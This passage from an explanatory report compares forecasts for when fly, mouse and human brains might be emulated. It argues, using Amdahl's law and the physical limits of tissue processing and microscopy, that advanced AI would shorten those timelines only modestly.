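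Forecasters less involved in the field expect a later date. In October 2025, the median answer of 173 forecasters to *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019), on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was November 2073. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) shows a range of 2042 to 2207 around that date. The range is too wide to show much more than that forecasters think emulation is unlikely in the next 15 years. Some forecasts may also be old, since the first question opened in 2019.

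| Forecast | Fly or larval fish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg (2014) | – | – | median 2064, if ever |
| Igarashi (2025) | – | around 2034 (simulation) | later than 2044 (simulation) |
| Metaculus (October 2025) | – | – | median 2073 |
| Schons (2026) | 2029 to 2034 | 2030s, or ten years later | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Allen Institute (2026) | 2029 to 2034 | – | a few decades away |

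The fly or fish forecast is the earliest useful test of Schons's later dates, which depend on it. If 2034 passes without a validated emulation of a small brain, those dates will lose most of their support. Success would strengthen the case for the mouse forecast, but it would not show that researchers can infer the activity they can't record in a larger brain, because they can already record nearly the whole brain of a larval fish.

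### Whether AI would bring the dates forward

Most of these forecasts extrapolate from the progress of human researchers. Progress might be far faster if AI systems could do much of the research. In a June 2025 mailing-list post, *Brain uploading by October 2028*, John Clark (2025) passed on a forecast of such faster progress. He thought it might be off by many months but not by many years. As of October 2026 no one has mapped a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one, so the forecast leaves two years for nearly all the work.

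Metaculus forecasters give only a 1 percent chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. They expect the first general AI system in the early 2030s, about four decades before a human brain emulation, which implies that emulation would still take that long with advanced AI available. They may have considered this and judged that the biology is slow. The dates may also be inconsistent, because different people answered the two questions and many of them probably didn't compare the dates.

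How much AI could help depends on how much of the work it can do. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Schons's timetable leaves about 22 years until a human emulation. If AI did half of that work 100 times faster, the whole would still take about 11 years. If it did 80 percent of the work at that speed, the whole would take less than five. Beyond a certain point, making the AI faster hardly shortens the total, because the remaining time goes into steps it has not changed. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

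Schons is sceptical that AI would shorten the timetable dramatically. Brain emulation requires people or machines to fix, cut, expand and stain tissue, and chemistry limits how fast these steps can go. The work has dozens of stages, and each has to succeed before the next can start. It also requires skills that take years of practice, expensive equipment, and human tissue, which raises ethical questions. Proofreading is the clearest exception, because it is done entirely on a computer.

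The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says emulation is very unlikely to arrive before advanced AI, but it estimates a much shorter time to emulation after that. If AI removed every obstacle except the physical ones, a human emulation might take as little as six months, and more realistically over a year. The essay was written with help from an AI model and calls many of its figures rough.

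The difference comes largely from assuming that more money can speed up physical work by dividing it. In the essay's plan, workers or robots cut a human brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and 16,000 microscopes image them in a year. Twice as many microscopes would take half as long. Other steps cannot be divided. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many laboratories do it, and neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before experiments can begin. A careful team would also complete at least one mouse brain first, because scanning destroys the brain and a missing molecular label could not be added afterwards.

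The plan for the microscopes is more speculative than it looks, because the figure of 16,000 assumes the speed of one existing instrument and the resolution of a slower method. The fast instrument's resolution is not yet fine enough. At the slower method's speed, the scan would need about 900,000 microscopes running for a year. An advanced AI might well design an instrument that combines the two, but it would still have to build it and test it on real tissue.

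Learning is another obstacle that more microscopes cannot remove. To predict how a brain changes over days, a modeller needs rules for how each kind of neuron and synapse responds to experience. The essay proposes finding these rules by stimulating neurons in a dish, preserving the neurons and measuring what changed. It estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough, or whether neurons in a dish follow the same rules as neurons in a brain.

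AI systems might instead derive the rules by simulating synapses molecule by molecule. The essay estimates that with current algorithms this costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as a laboratory experiment. To close that gap through cheaper computing alone, prices would have to halve 10 to 13 times, which would take 20 to 27 years at two years per halving. Better algorithms could shorten that time, but researchers would still need laboratory measurements to check that the simulated synapses behave like real ones.
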